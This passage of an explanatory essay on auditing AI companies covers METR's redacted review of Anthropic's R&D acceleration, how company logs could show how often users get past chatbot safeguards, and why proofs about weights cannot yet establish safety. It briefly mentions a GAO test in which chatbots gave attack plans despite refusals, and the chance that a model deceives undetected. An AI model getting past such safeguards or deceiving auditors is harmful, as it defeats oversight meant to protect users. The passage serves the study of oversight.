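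METR's first assessment with the deeper access, on how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's own research, came out very differently. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR was still free to publish its main conclusions about risk. Anthropic said it made the redactions to protect confidential information that could help other developers move faster.

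The earlier reviewers had seen only one report and had little confidential information to reveal, while the later team saw much more. Deeper access usually leads to more redactions, so the redactions do not show that Anthropic became less open between the two reviews, and the amount of missing text is a poor measure of how good an evaluation was.

METR had the right to state that Anthropic had made redactions and whether a finding depended on them, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. Without that right, a company could remove inconvenient evidence and nobody outside would notice. But readers still can't check how METR got from the evidence to its conclusions, and METR found that much of the redacted evidence had more than one plausible interpretation.

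The deeper access did reveal information that questioning Claude could not have. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) compares Anthropic's August report with a private version. METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from the mid-July models was low, but thought these models might already have crossed an early-warning threshold that Anthropic had set.

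*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes how the public and private versions differed. In the public version, Anthropic wrote that AI was making its research faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, Anthropic gave a central estimate just below 2 and said the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators. Anthropic also thought its estimate was more likely too high than too low, so the public statement wasn't false. But most readers would probably have imagined a figure noticeably below 2, and only someone who had seen both versions could correct that impression.

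So inside access has done better than outside tests on questions about the company itself. It's too early to say whether it is better at finding dangerous behaviour in deployed models, because METR's assessment was about the speed of research. Inside assessments are also harder to repeat. Any competent group could repeat the institute's test of ChatGPT, but another team could check METR's findings only if Anthropic let it in. EconoTimes reports that Irene Solaiman, head of policy at Hugging Face, has argued that evaluators need expertise and repeatable tests as well as access.

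### What only logs can show

An auditor with complete access to the weights couldn't settle the argument about hotlines. Using the model doesn't change its weights, so they contain no record of what users asked or what ChatGPT answered. Test prompts show only the answers testers received. A company's logs can record what users wrote, what the system replied, whether a filter activated and whether an alert was sent. These logs are usually the best evidence of how often something happens in real use.

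Bot Mutiny reports OpenAI's own figure of more than 200 referrals to the police between July and September 2026. An outsider can't check or estimate this number. Even if it is exactly right, it doesn't show how many users made serious threats. Two hundred referrals would be reassuring if there had been 210 such users and alarming if there had been 20,000. To find out, an auditor would have to examine conversations that OpenAI didn't refer.

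Logs could also show how often other users get past the safeguards, which GAO's test did not measure. The chatbots had refused some of GAO's requests, removed information or suspended accounts, so the companies probably had records of these events. Each company could search for other users who met the same safeguards and kept going, then count how many received a plan. Finding hundreds would make a fix urgent, while finding none would mean that nobody else had yet used the weakness GAO found.

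Rare cases take work to find in logs. Suppose again that 10,000 of 10 million conversations are about self-harm. An auditor who reads 1,000 at random will find about one. A classifier that catches 90% of the relevant conversations and wrongly flags 1% of the others will flag about 108,900, of which 9,000 are relevant. The auditor then has to read about 12 flagged conversations to find each relevant one. Estimating the share that included a hotline to within 5 percentage points takes about 400 relevant conversations, so the auditor has to read about 4,800 flagged ones, which is perhaps a few weeks' work for a small team. The estimate would still leave out the 1,000 relevant conversations the classifier missed, which may be the ones where ChatGPT also failed to detect the danger.

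Privacy is the main objection. Few teenagers who tell a chatbot about self-harm expect an auditor to read the conversation. The company could run the auditor's classifier on its own servers, remove names, let a few people bound by confidentiality read a sample and release only the totals. This would protect users fairly well, but the auditor would have to check that the company hadn't left out any conversations before the search. Testers could hold some conversations beforehand and see whether those turn up in the logs, much like the verification queries in a fairness audit.

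Logs cover only what has already happened. If nobody has yet tried to plan a bombing with a new model, its logs will contain no failures of that kind, and GAO's method will reveal more. Companies may also delete conversations after a while or record too little to reconstruct what went wrong. Before the audit starts, an auditor who expects to need logs should ask the company to keep them.

### Why the weights don't yet prove safety

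Testing can't rule out rare failures, so it would be better to prove from the weights that they can't occur. Researchers have done this for very small networks. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) examined networks designed to help drones avoid collisions. Each had 300 simple units and took five numbers as input, including the distance to the other aircraft. One proof showed that a network would advise a sharp right turn whenever another aircraft was close and approaching from the left. The proof covered every possible combination of inputs in that situation.

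A language model has billions of weights and vastly more possible inputs. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10⁵⁰⁰⁰ different prompts of 1,000 tokens. A proof that covers all of them has to use some property of the weights rather than check each prompt, and the methods that work for small networks are far too slow for large ones.

Faster methods wouldn't be enough, because someone would first have to state exactly what to prove. "Never help anyone plan an attack" is harder to write as a formula than "advise a sharp right turn", since the same answer about fertiliser or power lines could help a farmer, an engineer or an attacker. Auditors could train a second model to recognise dangerous answers and try to prove that the chatbot never gives an answer this model would flag. But the second model makes mistakes too, so the proof wouldn't rule out dangerous answers that it fails to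 recognise.

Studying a model's internal activity is more practical, but it gives weaker evidence. An auditor who finds no part of the model that becomes active when it deceives someone may have missed one.

Even a perfect proof about the model would not cover the rest of the product. ChatGPT for Teens adds settings, prompts, classifiers and interface features to the model, and several of the faults the institute reported, such as the missing parental alerts, concern these additions. A proof about single answers would also miss harm that builds up over a conversation. GAO said the information in the attack plans wasn't new, so many of the individual facts may have been harmless, and the danger came from combining them.
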